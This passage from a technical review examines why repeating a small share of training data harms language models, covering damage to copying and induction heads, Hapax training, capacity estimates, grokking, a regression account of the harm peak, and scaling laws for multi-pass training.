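Scores differ somewhat between training runs by chance, and because the slope is shallow, a small chance difference can become a large factor. The main comparison also uses 3% repetition, the lowest fraction the researchers included when they mapped the harmful range, because they considered their 1% runs too noisy. At 3%, the damage to held-out loss is small, so errors in measuring it matter more. The 1.47 is an average over several model sizes, which should remove some of the noise. "Up to 3" is a maximum, and maxima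 tend to reflect lucky or unlucky runs, although the researchers saw a reduction of this size in several models.

Another objection to effective parameter counts, from Chudnovsky and colleagues, is that they are hard to compare between models of different sizes and training lengths. Their replacement, lost compute, would have the same slope problem if applied to copying, because it would also need a curve of copying against compute in clean models. If that curve were shallow, a small drop in copying would again translate into a large loss of compute.

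### Single predictions

Comparing the probabilities of individual words avoids the conversion. Hernandez and colleagues trained small models with one or two layers and no MLPs, with and without repeated data, and compared their predictions on the Harry Potter paragraph token by token. They looked especially at names that had already appeared, since copying is the obvious way to predict those. In the one-layer comparison, repeated data made up 10% of the damaged model's training tokens. The last column below gives the damaged model's extra penalty on each token, calculated from the two models' probabilities.

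| Layers | Token to predict | Clean model | Damaged model | Extra penalty (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "ters" in each of the last three "Potters" | over 97% | under 4% | over 3.2 |
| 2 | "ley" in the second "Dursley" | 92% | 10% | 2.2 |
| 2 | "leys" in the second "Dursleys" | 44% | 4.9% | 2.2 |
| 2 | "ley" in "unDursleyish" | 68% | 0.4% | 5.1 |

The last row shows what the paper calls fuzzy copying, because the familiar name appears inside a new word. The clean model gives "ley" odds of about 2 to 1 in favour, while the damaged model gives it odds of about 250 to 1 against. The odds differ by a factor of more than 500.

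These are some of the worst cases in one paragraph, and the researchers picked them out by eye. In the one-layer comparison, the clean model did better on most of the repeated names. The two-layer results were more mixed, and the damaged model did slightly better on a few names, with odds about 1.1 times as high. A count over thousands of repeated names would better show how common the large failures are. But failures this large on such easy tokens would be surprising if the damaged models were only a little worse at everything.

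### What failed inside the models

Repeated data can damage copying even in models without induction heads. One-layer models have none and copy through skip-trigrams instead. Hernandez and colleagues describe the failures on "Potters" as damage to this cruder method, and measured by odds, these failures are at least as bad as the failure on "unDursleyish".

This also makes the two-layer failures harder to interpret. A two-layer model can contain simple copying heads as well as induction heads, and Olsson and colleagues considered copying heads the only other plausible source of in-context learning in two-layer models without MLPs. When a damaged two-layer model fails on "Dursley", damage to either kind of head could be the cause. The drop in prefix-matching scores is evidence that induction heads are damaged, but we can't tell from it how much of the failure on any particular word comes from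 them.

Hernandez and colleagues investigated this by applying a method called logit attribution to the two-layer models. A logit is the score a model gives to a candidate token before it turns the scores into probabilities. In a transformer without MLPs, each head adds directly to these scores, so researchers can calculate how much a given head raised or lowered the score of the correct token. The team ran a clean model and a damaged model on two copies of the paragraph, and the same head appeared to be the induction head in both models.

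They were testing two possible explanations, that the induction head contributes less than it should and that other heads interfere by promoting the wrong tokens. They saw weak signs of both, including more activity from the other heads in the damaged model, but no clear evidence for either. In their discussion, they suggest that a skip-trigram head seems to have entirely replaced the induction head in the worst two-layer model, which gained nothing from extra copies. The attribution still shows an apparent induction head in a damaged model, so total replacement may not be the usual pattern.

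Even a clear attribution would only have described the failure. Showing that weak induction heads cause the bad copying would require changing the heads and measuring the effect on copying. For example, researchers could delete the induction heads from a clean model and from a damaged one. If the heads had already stopped working in the damaged model, deleting them should hardly affect it, while the clean model should get much worse. Hernandez and colleagues ran no experiment of this kind. They argue that the joint decline of copying and induction heads adds to the evidence that these heads are responsible for in-context learning. This evidence is weak because repeated data harms many things at once, and any two of them will tend to decline together.

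The result about induction heads also appears to have had no published replication in the four years since. Chudnovsky and colleagues repeated the original work most closely, in 2026, but measured only held-out loss. Two independent sets of experiments now support the existence of a harmful middle range, but only one of them shows damage to induction heads.

### Could lost copying explain the wider loss?

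Ordinary text contains a lot of repetition, so a model that copies badly will also have a higher held-out loss. The damage to copying might therefore explain the whole increase in loss. Judging this requires knowing how much of ordinary text a model can predict by copying, and what else goes wrong when it can't copy.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) offer evidence on both in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, which first appeared as *In-Context Learning Without Copying*. They trained language models with a billion parameters using a method that removes the reward for copying. The method is called Hapax, after the linguistic term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

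When a pair of adjacent tokens has already occurred in the same context, the rule excludes the model's prediction of the pair's second token from the loss. If "D urs ley" appears twice, for example, the loss omits the predictions of the second "urs" and the second "ley". The repeated text stays in the context, and the model can still use it to predict other tokens. The rule removed 13.2 billion of the training run's 41.7 billion tokens, or 31.7%, from the loss.

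The method reduced copying but did not eliminate it. By the end of training, accuracy at continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens was 66% lower than in a model with ordinary training. A stricter version of the rule, which also ignored pairs of similar tokens, lowered it by 89%. Şahin and colleagues also trained a control model, ignoring the same number of positions but choosing them at random, to check that the models hadn't failed just because they had fewer tokens to learn from. After 5,000 training steps, the control continued random sequences correctly 93.5% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the Hapax model.

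At the same point, loss on ordinary validation text was 2.67 nats for the ordinary model, 2.70 for the random control and 3.76 for Hapax. Suppressing copying raised the loss by more than a nat per token, far more than the general damage in the repeated-data experiments, so it is quite possible that a partial loss of copying accounts for all of that damage.

By a rough calculation, a modest loss of copying ability could account for the whole reduction in effective model size. Hernandez and colleagues estimate that halving an 800-million-parameter model raises its loss from about 2.0 to 2.2 nats, so the 1.15-fold reduction at 3% repetition corresponds to about 0.04 nats. If all of this fell on the 31.7% of tokens that complete an earlier pair, the loss on each would rise by about 0.13 nats, making the model's probability for the right token about 12% lower. The twofold reduction in the 10%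 runs would require about 0.63 extra nats on each of these tokens. The failures on "Dursley" and "Potters" were several times larger than that.

Both inputs to this calculation favor the copying explanation. Many repeated pairs are phrases such as "of the", which a model can predict without copying, so the share of text that depends on copying is below 31.7%. A simple inability to copy would also add less than the full nat of extra loss. Under the Hapax rule, a token that would complete an earlier pair is never correct at a position that counts toward the loss. The best strategy is therefore to lower the probability of such tokens, and the models seem to have learned to do this. Their accuracy at continuing repeated natural text declined over training. Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six lowered the probability of the token they should have copied, compared with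 two in the ordinary model.

Those six heads also matter for interpreting the 2022 results. They attend to the right place but suppress the token they find there. Judged by a prefix-matching score, they would count as healthy induction heads, even though they make copying worse.

The calculation only shows that lost copying is large enough to explain the wider damage. A slight decline on every token would produce the same average. To distinguish the two explanations, one could sort held-out tokens by whether they complete an earlier pair and compare clean and damaged models on each group. Hernandez and colleagues report no such comparison. The comparison would need no new training if their models still exist, and it would probably be more informative than more measurements of heads.

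On tokens that copying could not predict, the Hapax model had a slightly lower loss than the ordinary model at the two context positions that Şahin and colleagues examined. This suggests that losing the ability to copy does not by itself make a model worse at predicting such tokens. If models trained on repeated data do worse on them, lost copying can't be the only cause of the damage.

Some evidence suggests that the damage extends beyond copying. Hernandez and colleagues found extra damage on Python code mostly at high repeated-token fractions, whereas prefix matching suffered disproportionately only at low ones. A single failing circuit could not easily produce both patterns. Chudnovsky and colleagues also reproduced the loss peak in linear regression, which has no attention heads and copies nothing. The peak can therefore arise without any damage to copying, though this doesn't show that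 it does so in language models. Most likely, bad copying accounts for part of the general loss, perhaps a large part at low repeated-token fractions, while some broader kind of damage causes both.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

"In-context learning" often means more than copying. For example, a prompt might list several countries with their capitals and end with a new country, and the model has to answer with a capital that isn't in the prompt. If induction heads were responsible for this ability, repeated data could damage it too.

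Şahin and colleagues tested it with 34 tasks whose answers the model generally has to produce itself. Average accuracy was 19.5% after Hapax training, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. Accuracy fell much more on copying tasks, for example from 94.9% to 19.1% at picking the first of three listed words.

Some of the 34 tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples and a model can score by repeating it. When the researchers reran the tests with examples that never contained the right answer, Hapax came out ahead, at 22.1% against 15.1%. This overstates its advantage, because the new setting penalises repeating answers from the prompt, which Hapax had trained the model not to do. For example, if the task is to label a sentence positive or negative and the right answer is "positive", every example is labelled "negative", so a model that copies will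 be wrong. Tasks such as forming plurals and past tenses are a better guide, because excluding the right answer hardly changes them. On these, Hapax still scored 39.9% against 30.3%.

The accuracies are generally low, as expected for models of this size, and the main result comes from one run of each kind. Two further runs with different random seeds, and a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters, showed similar trends. The study is good evidence that a model can learn this kind of task while copying poorly.

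Yin and Steinhardt identify other heads, called function-vector heads, that seem to let the model learn a task from examples in the prompt instead. Each carries a compact representation of the task, such as "give the capital". To find them, the researchers record a head's average output on prompts with correct examples of a task. They then shuffle the answers in new prompts so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task, insert the recorded output and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises. If the rise is large, they classify the head as a function-vector head.

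These heads overlap very little with induction heads. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% on both measures, and in the others the overlap was between 5% and 15%. However, a head that ranked near the top on one measure usually ranked fairly high on the other, so experiments that delete the strongest induction heads will also remove some heads that contribute to function vectors.

When Yin and Steinhardt deleted induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads, accuracy on tasks learned from examples hardly changed. In models with more than a billion parameters, this did about as much harm as deleting random heads. Deleting function-vector heads while sparing induction heads still caused a large drop. They think the overlap between the two kinds of head explains why earlier work, including that of Crosbie and Shutova, found induction heads so important. In their smallest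 model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds mattered about equally, so the difference in importance seems to develop with model size.

The results changed when they used the measure of in-context learning from Olsson and colleagues, which compares the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. By this measure, deleting induction heads did more harm than deleting function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models grew. Şahin and colleagues found that this happens because the measure mostly tracks copying. When they left out tokens that the model could predict by copying, the measure no longer showed its well-known sudden jump early in training.

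Hernandez and colleagues used the same kind of measure, how loss falls over the course of a passage, for their 2022 finding that repeated data also harms in-context learning in general. The finding probably reflects the same damage to copying, seen in ordinary text, and it provides little evidence about learning tasks from examples.

Damage to induction heads could still harm that ability indirectly. In the Pythia models, whose developers released snapshots from throughout training, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads start out with high induction scores, which later decline. If a model needs working induction heads to develop function-vector heads, early damage to its induction heads could weaken its function-vector heads too. The Hapax models are evidence against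 this dependence, because they formed fewer and weaker induction heads but still developed function-vector heads that mattered for the tasks.

But Hapax training leaves a model's capacity free for other things, while memorising a large pool of documents may take capacity away from everything. Hernandez and colleagues measured loss and did not test how well their models learn from examples, so the effect of repeated data on that ability is still unknown.

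## Why memorised text might crowd out copying

A good explanation of the harm has to fit three observations. Repeated text harms the model more than just losing the fresh text it replaces would, the harm is greatest at an intermediate repeat count, and copying suffers more than general prediction does. Researchers have looked for the cause in how much memorising reduces the training loss, in competition inside the network, and in the statistics of duplicated data. Each idea fits only some of the observations.

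### What memorising saves

Hernandez and colleagues start from three rough numbers. An 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0 nats per token, a model half that size has about 2.2, and perfectly memorised text has a loss of 0. Suppose that a tenth of the training tokens are repeats, and that memorising them makes the larger model only as good as the smaller one on everything else. Its average training loss is then

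$$0.9\times2.2+0.1\times0=1.98$$

This average is slightly below 2.0, the loss of a model that memorised nothing. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average, so it would favour the damaged model, even though that model is worse on all new text.

The same arithmetic sets a limit on the damage. If a model's normal loss is L and a fraction f of its training tokens are repeats, perfect memorisation outweighs an increase of Δ in the loss on fresh text as long as

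$$\Delta<\frac{f}{1-f}\,L$$

The table compares this limit with the damage in the worst runs. For the 2022 runs, the last column gives effective model sizes converted into nats, assuming that halving a model's size multiplies its loss by 1.1.

| Runs | Repeated-token fraction | Limit (nats) | Worst increase (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3% | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 2022 | 10% | 0.22 | 0.2 |
| 2022 | 50% | 2.0 | 0.75 |
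| 2026, 344 million parameters | 10% | 0.33 | 0.08 |

Every increase is below its limit, which is consistent with the argument. But the increases in the last two rows are far below their limits, so something other than the limit must determine how bad the damage gets.

The argument also leaves out a better outcome, in which the model memorises the repeats and keeps its loss of 2.0 on everything else. Its average loss would then be 1.80, well below the damaged model's 1.98. Training would favour this model, and the runs with 10,000 passes over a million tokens come fairly close to it. Memorising lowers the average loss even with the damage, which explains why training would allow the damage. But the damage isn't necessary, and the arithmetic doesn't explain why memorising should cause it.

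The calculation also leaves out the repeat count. Ten repeats and a thousand repeats give the same answer if the fraction of repeated tokens is the same, so the argument can't by itself explain why a middle range of repeat counts is harmful. Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't settle when the trade is "necessary or possible", and they turn to the model's limited capacity for an answer.

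The argument also explains little about copying. Once a model has memorised a document, it can predict the text without copying, so that document no longer helps to train the copying heads. In the main runs, the heads lose at most a tenth of their training data this way, and copying helps to predict the remaining 90% of the tokens as much as before.

### Memorised examples in a toy model

For memorising to damage other abilities, the two must compete for something. Researchers at Anthropic built a model small enough to show such a competition directly. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained a network to compress a list of 10,000 numbers into just two and then rebuild the list:

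$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx+b)$$

Here x is the original list, W is the matrix that compresses it, b is a list of adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each of the 10,000 positions in x stands for a feature, a property that an example may or may not have. Each feature is present in only one example in a thousand. The compressed version has just two numbers, so the researchers could plot it as a point on a page.

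When Henighan and colleagues trained the network on a few examples, the points for those examples formed a regular polygon, with a separate direction for each example, while the directions for the 10,000 features had no clear arrangement. When they trained it on many examples, five of the features formed a pentagon and the network largely left out the other 9,995. They call a direction that stands for one training example a "data point feature" and a direction that stands for a property shared by many examples a "generalizing feature". Only generalizing features help with new examples. As the amount of training data increased between these two extremes, the error on new examples rose before it fell, a form of double descent.

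Adam Jermyn extended the experiment by repeating one example, and the paper includes his results. With two or three copies, nothing changed. With five copies among 30,000 examples, or about 0.02% of the training data, the network learned four general features instead of five, and the repeated example took the place of the fifth.

A rough calculation, which is not Jermyn's, shows why the change might come at about that point. The researchers scaled every example to a squared length of 1, so 30,000 examples contain 30,000 units of squared length, or 3 for each feature on average. Learning an average feature can therefore remove at most about 3 units of error, while memorising an example that appears r times can remove up to r units. Memorising should begin to remove more error than learning a feature at somewhat more than three copies, since the features the network learns are probably more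 common than average. Hernandez and colleagues describe the same trade-off, but here it is unavoidable because two dimensions have room for only about five features.

There are good reasons to doubt that this carries over to language models. The 344-million-parameter model from the 2026 experiments has 576 dimensions at each position instead of two. Henighan and colleagues also point out that memorised passages should be easy to pack tightly. A model reads only one at a time, so their representations can overlap without interfering. If so, memorised text should crowd out less than other kinds of knowledge do.

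The toy result has also become less secure. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), Jermyn and two of the original researchers reported that the messy stage between memorising and generalising arose partly because the networks were poorly trained. After trying many learning rates, they found that memorising gave the lowest training error up to about 500,000 examples, although the best networks increasingly memorised clusters of similar examples instead of single ones. At 30,000 examples, a better-trained network would probably not have learned the five general features. The displacement Jermyn found therefore happened in a network that had not fit its data as well as it could. The result is still relevant, since no language model reaches the best fit to its data either, but it shows only that displacement is possible and doesn't measure whether it happens in language models.

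### Competing circuits

Another line of work studies grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right. Researchers usually study it with modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Varma and colleagues (2023) explained grokking as a competition between a circuit that memorises answers and a circuit that computes them. The computing circuit takes longer to form but needs smaller weights. Most training methods include weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero, and this eventually favours the computing circuit.

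In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024), Huang, Hu and colleagues trained networks on 3,000 addition problems modulo 113, mixed with 3,000 to 6,000 subtraction problems that had random answers. No rule predicts random answers, so the networks could only memorise them, and a circuit that computes answers could never replace that memorisation. The networks failed on new addition problems unless they were about 1,570 times larger than a network that learns addition alone.

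This effect is far larger than any seen in language models, and it clearly shows that having to memorise one thing can prevent a network from generalising on another. A lack of storage is a poor explanation, though. The small networks in the same paper easily memorised up to 4,000 addition problems, so several thousand more answers might need a network a few times larger, but hardly one 1,570 times larger. Doubling the number of random answers also barely changed the network size at which addition succeeded.

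Huang and colleagues then divided the network's MLP into two parts, one used only for addition and the other only for the random answers. Smaller networks could now learn to add. This is the most direct evidence that sharing parameters causes the problem, because reducing the sharing also reduced the effect.

The mere presence of something to memorise does not explain the damage from repeated text. If it did, a tiny pool repeated 10,000 times would be as harmful as any other, but the measured damage falls again at that extreme. This limits the comparison in which the repeated pool corresponds to the random answers and the induction heads to the computing circuit.

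The order of events may also differ from grokking, where the computing circuit forms late, after the network has memorised its examples. Induction heads form early. If they formed between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, as in Olsson and colleagues' models, then an 800-million-parameter model with 100 repeats spread over 100 billion tokens would have trained on each repeated document only two to five times by then. It could hardly have memorised the pool, so memorisation would have to dismantle a working circuit instead of preventing one from forming. In very small models, memorisation could come first. A 1.5-million-parameter model's harmful range starts near 1,500 repeats, so by the same point it would have trained on each repeated document at least 35 times.

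Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, suggest that whether a model memorises first depends on how quickly it can memorise compared with how quickly it can generalise. They trained small transformers on modular division and measured how many passes through the data each one needed to get new problems right, and how many the same model needed to memorise an equal amount of random answers. Some models had more than enough capacity to memorise the division problems but generalised without memorising first, because generalising was faster. As models grow, memorising speeds up more than generalising. The size at which memorising becomes faster correlates with the size at which grokking begins, though with a consistent offset.

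If the harm depends on how fast a model memorises, it should peak at a certain repeat count (the number of passes through the repeated pool), however long the run is. Larger models memorise faster, so they should reach the peak in fewer passes. Chudnovsky and colleagues found both patterns. However, for data that fill 2% of a model's capacity, Song and Ye's formula gives about 15 passes, while the peaks in the 2026 language models lie between roughly 150 and 1,400. The formula also depends only on the share of capacity filled, and nobody has shown that it holds for text.

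### How much room the repeated text needs

Hernandez and colleagues suspected that memorising the pool takes up "a large fraction of the model's capacity" in the harmful range. There was no good way to check this in 2022, but there is now, because researchers have since measured how much a transformer can store.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on sequences of random tokens. Such text has no patterns to learn, so any improvement in prediction must come from memorisation. As they increased the amount of text, the total a model memorised rose and then levelled off, and they took that level as its capacity. This capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter in models of up to 20 million parameters. Storing each weight with twice the precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. They also cite Allen-Zhu and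 Li's earlier estimate of about 2 bits.

The largest model in the 2026 experiments did worst when its repeated pool held about 4.5 million tokens. Its loss on new text was then about 3.015 nats per token, or 4.35 bits (a nat is 1.44 bits). This is roughly what the model has to store for each token, because it can already predict the rest from its general knowledge of language. The share of its capacity that the pool would fill is

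$$\frac{4.5\times10^{6}\times4.35}{3.44\times10^{8}\times3.6}\approx0.016$$

or 1.6%. This is a rough calculation from published figures, and nobody has measured it directly. The result depends on the storage estimate and on whether to count the token tables, which hold half of this model's parameters.

| Bits per parameter | Share of all 344 million parameters | Share of the 169 million outside the tables |
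|---|---|---|
| 3.6 (Morris and colleagues) | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| 2 (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 0.785 (Song and Ye) | 7.2% | 15% |

The bottom row comes from tiny models that read four tokens at a time, so it is probably much too pessimistic for a language model. The same method gives a larger share for the 800-million-parameter model of 2022, whose pool of 100 million tokens, at about 2.9 bits each, would fill about 10% of its capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter. Yet that model performed like one half its size. So the pools are too small for the simplest capacity explanation, in which the model runs out of room and has to lose something.

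The estimate also puts these results far from the usual threshold for double descent. Morris and colleagues saw the error on new text start to fall again once the training data exceeded the model's capacity. In the 2026 run, the pool is far below capacity and the whole training set is more than 20 times capacity.

Memorised text could still damage copying by competing with it for particular parts of the network. Each attention head in the 344-million-parameter model has about 295,000 parameters, which could store about a million bits, so the pool would fill about 18 of the model's 448 heads. If about 3% of the model's heads were strong induction heads, the share that Crosbie and Shutova found in a much larger model, there would be about 13 of them. The pool could therefore overwrite every strong induction head if training happened to store it there, even though it would fill only a few per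 cent of the model. There is no evidence that this happens, and the MLPs are generally thought to hold most memorised facts.

Morris and colleagues also trained each model for a million steps, which leaves plenty of time to pack information tightly. A model that passes over its pool 150 times while learning from billions of other tokens may store the pool much less efficiently and disturb many more weights than necessary. The estimate is therefore only a minimum for the room the pool takes up.

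One pattern suggests that capacity plays some role. If capacity is calculated from only the parameters outside the tables, the worst pool fills about 2% to 3% of it in all six models on the standard training budget, although the largest model is 34 times the size of the smallest. This would be expected if the harm peaked when the pool filled a certain small share of capacity. But the worst pool grows with the length of the run, so the share is constant only when the training budget is tied to model size, and the pattern may be a coincidence.

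### A peak without attention heads

Chudnovsky and colleagues also offer an explanation based on ordinary linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. It relies on copies of an example sharing the same peculiarities, and does not involve circuits or storage.

Suppose a model predicts house prices from floor area and number of rooms, and its data don't record which houses overlook a lake. If every house appears once, the effect of lake views mostly averages out. But if one lakeside house appears 20 times, its high price influences the fit as much as 20 separate houses would. The model then attributes the extra money to floor area, and its predictions for other houses get worse.

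Each training row contains m observed inputs. Part of the target, z, comes from inputs the learner can't observe. These inputs are independent of the observed ones, and z has variance σ². In the training data, n rows appear once and d rows appear r times each.

1. Least squares chooses the weights with the smallest squared error on the training rows. They differ from the true weights by $a=(X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}z$, where X is the table of observed inputs and z lists the unobserved part for every row.
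2. With independent inputs of variance 1, the expected squared error on a new row is $\sigma^2+\|a\|^2$. The first term is unavoidable, so the excess error is $\|a\|^2$.
3. Let $C_u$ be the sum of $xx^{\top}$ over the rows that appear once, and $C_d$ the same sum over the distinct repeated rows. Counting copies gives $X^{\top}X=C_u+rC_d$. Call this matrix A.
4. The copies of a repeated row all have the same z, so they add up instead of averaging out. Together they contribute r times as much to $X^{\top}z$, and therefore r² times as much to its variance, which is $\sigma^2(C_u+r^2C_d)$.
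5. Combining these, the expected excess error in units of σ² is

$$\mathrm{tr}\left[A^{-2}\,(C_u+r^2C_d)\right]$$

where tr means the sum of the diagonal entries. The r² is the source of the trouble. With r independent rows in place of r copies, it would be r.

Two approximations make this easy to evaluate. With many unique rows, $C_u$ is close to n times the identity matrix. If there are few repeated rows, their inputs are nearly at right angles to one another, each with a squared length of about m. The excess error is then

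$$\frac{m-d}{n}+d\,\frac{n+r^2m}{(n+rm)^2}$$

Suppose a dataset has 900 unique rows, 50 observed inputs and 100 repeated rows, counting copies. Repeats then make up a tenth of the data, as in the language-model experiments.

| Distinct repeated rows | Copies of each | Excess error |
|---|---|---|
| None (1,000 unique rows) | – | 0.050 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.055 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.075 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.079 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.075 |
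| 1 | 100 | 0.069 |

For the row with 5 items, the first term is 45/900 = 0.050 and the second is 5 × 20,900/1,900² = 0.029. Deleting all 100 repeated rows would give 50/900, or 0.056. Keeping the copies is therefore worse than deleting them at most repeat counts, and the harm is greatest at intermediate counts.

The error comes back down because the harm from a single item is limited. The fit absorbs about half of the item's unexplained part with 20 copies and about 85% with 100. It can't absorb more than all of it, so each further copy adds less harm. The total is also fixed at 100 rows, so more copies of each item means fewer such items. This fits what Hernandez and colleagues suspected about tiny pools, but here the peak follows from the algebra.

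Some evidence supports a cause this general. Hernandez and colleagues also saw double descent in one-layer models with no MLPs, which can't form induction heads, so damage to induction heads can't be the only cause of the peak.

The regression matches language models less well in its details. In the simplified formula, the worst repeat count is a little above n/m. Quadrupling the data set, with a tenth of it still repeated, raises the worst repeat count from about 22 to about 76 but barely changes the worst number of distinct items. In language models, by contrast, longer training left the worst repeat count nearly unchanged and increased the worst number of distinct items. Chudnovsky and colleagues say that their formulas suggest only a weak dependence on the number of unique rows, but this does not hold for the worst repeat count in this example.

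The bigger gap in the regression account is that it can explain why held-out loss has a peak, but not why copying suffers most. A regression has no mechanism that works regardless of content, so nothing in it corresponds to an induction head. In a regression, the harm from repetition lies along the inputs of the repeated items, so predictions suffer most on new examples that resemble them. The random sequences used for the prefix-matching score resemble no repeated document, yet prefix matching on them got worse.

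### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The easiest test would be to change what the repeated pool contains. A random token from the 2026 models' vocabulary carries about 17 bits, roughly four times as many as a token of ordinary text. If storage determines which pool size does the most harm, that size should be about a quarter as large for random tokens. The regression account instead predicts that random tokens would do little harm to performance on ordinary text, because they hardly resemble it.

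Another option is to repeat documents from a single field, such as law, and keep the rest of the training text general. If regression explains the damage, it should fall mainly on new legal text, whereas damage to a general copying circuit should appear wherever names and phrases recur, in recipes as much as in legal text. Hernandez and colleagues suggested repeating data from a different distribution as future work, though not specifically for this purpose.

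Researchers could test for competition with a design like Huang and colleagues' divided network. They could widen a language model's MLPs by a few per cent and let only the repeated documents use the extra part. In a second model, all text would use it. If copying recovers equally in both models, the original model lacked capacity. If it recovers only in the first, the damage comes from storing memorised text in the same weights as everything else. Recovery in the first model wouldn't count against the regression account, though, because the extra part could also absorb the peculiarities of the repeated documents.

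Measurements during training would give the most useful evidence about copying. Researchers could track the prefix-matching score alongside the loss on the repeated documents and, in some runs, start the repeats only after induction heads have formed. If the heads form normally and then weaken as the model memorises the repeated documents, that would suggest that memorisation displaces them. If late repeats do not harm copying, early memorisation probably prevents the heads from forming properly.

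Hernandez and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment also suggests a test that needs little compute. Their damaged model forgot the repeated documents when they trained it on Python, but they reported only its loss. Testing its copying often during that training would show whether the ability returns as soon as the memorised text fades or only after enough further training to rebuild the circuit. An immediate return would mean that the circuit was still there and something was interfering with it.

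## When repetition is harmless or helps

Developers have trained large models on several passes over the same corpus with almost no loss in performance, and in some experiments repetition made a model learn faster or score higher. These cases help narrow down when repetition does harm.

### Repeating a whole corpus

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, studied how to train language models when fresh text runs out. They trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, and always repeated the entire corpus rather than part of it. A model with 8.7 billion parameters, trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens, ended with a validation loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained for one pass over 178 billion tokens.

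They summarise the value of repeats as effective data, the amount of fresh text that would do as much good:

$$D' = U\left[1+15\left(1-e^{-r/15}\right)\right]$$

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, r is the number of passes after the first, and 15 is a fitted constant. Four passes are worth about 3.7 passes of fresh text, 16 passes are worth about 10.5, and no number of passes is worth more than 16. In this formula, each further pass adds less, but none does harm. Muennighoff and colleagues note that this is too optimistic for heavy repetition, since the loss began to rise midway through training in runs with 44 passes.

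The four-pass run had a far larger share of repeated tokens than the damaging runs of 2022 and 2026. The table shows how else they differed.

| Run | Parameters | Repeated pool (tokens) | Repeat count | Repeated-token fraction | Parameters per token in the pool | Average gap between copies (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 8.7 billion | 44 billion | 4 | 100% | 0.2 | 44 billion |
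| Hernandez and colleagues | 800 million | 100 million | 100 | 10% | 8 | 1 billion |
| Chudnovsky and colleagues | 344 million | 4.5 million | 155 | 10% | 76 | 44 million |

The 8.7-billion-parameter model could not have memorised its 44-billion-token corpus. At 3.6 bits of capacity per parameter and roughly 3 bits per token, storing the corpus would take about four times the model's capacity. The small pools in the other two runs fit easily within their models' capacity, and the models trained on them often enough to learn them.

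Repeating the whole dataset also leaves every document with the same weight. In the linear regression that Chudnovsky and colleagues used to explain the harm from repetition, duplicating every row r times multiplies both $X^{\top}X$ and $X^{\top}z$ by r, so the factor cancels and the fit doesn't change. The only loss is the fresh data that the copies replace. Copies distort the fit only when some rows are repeated more than others.

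The low repeat count alone might also explain the mild result. For a model with 8.7 billion parameters, the 2022 formula puts the start of the harmful range at about 11 repeats, and the 2026 formula puts the worst case at about 7. Both numbers are large extrapolations, but four passes is below both, so the results don't conflict.

### When extra passes start to hurt

Four passes are not always cheap. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, for up to 16 passes over 50 million to 6 billion tokens of web text. For each run, they estimated the loss it would have reached if every repeated token had been fresh, then measured how far the actual loss exceeded this. Their simplest formula for the excess is

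$$\text{excess loss} = P\,r\,\frac{N}{U}$$

where N is the number of parameters, P is a fitted constant, and r and U have the same meaning as above. The rest of their formula still counts repeated tokens as useful training data, so each extra pass has both a benefit and a cost. Past some point, the cost grows faster.

The number four isn't special, because the penalty also depends on the ratio N/U. For the 8.7-billion-parameter model above, r × N/U is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. For a 1-billion-parameter model trained for four passes over 100 million tokens, it is 3 × 10 = 30, so the formula gives a penalty 50 times as large for the same number of passes.

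Lovelace and colleagues tested their formula by using it to choose a model. They fixed the distinct text at 500 million tokens, worked out the best model size and number of passes under each of three formulas, and trained all three models. The losses below are converted from the perplexities they report.

| Formula used to choose the model | Choice at 10¹⁹ operations | Loss (nats) | Choice at 2 × 10¹⁹ operations | Loss (nats) |
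|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, which treats repeats as fresh | 390 million parameters, 8 passes | 2.94 | 700 million, 10 passes | 3.02 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 550 million, 6 passes | 2.93 | 950 million, 7 passes | 2.96 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 700 million, 5 passes | 2.92 | 2.2 billion, 3 passes | 2.88 |

In the first two rows, doubling the compute made the model worse. Repeating a whole corpus can therefore also do harm, even with far fewer repeats than in the small-pool experiments.

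Lovelace and colleagues favour larger models and fewer passes, while Muennighoff and colleagues favoured smaller models and more passes. Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the curve for single-pass training that Muennighoff and colleagues used as their baseline. That curve came from other researchers' runs and explained only 71% of the variation in loss among Muennighoff and colleagues' own 29 single-pass runs. A curve fitted to those 29 runs explains 99%, and when it is used as the baseline, the two analyses agree. The result for four passes is unaffected because it comes from comparing two runs directly.

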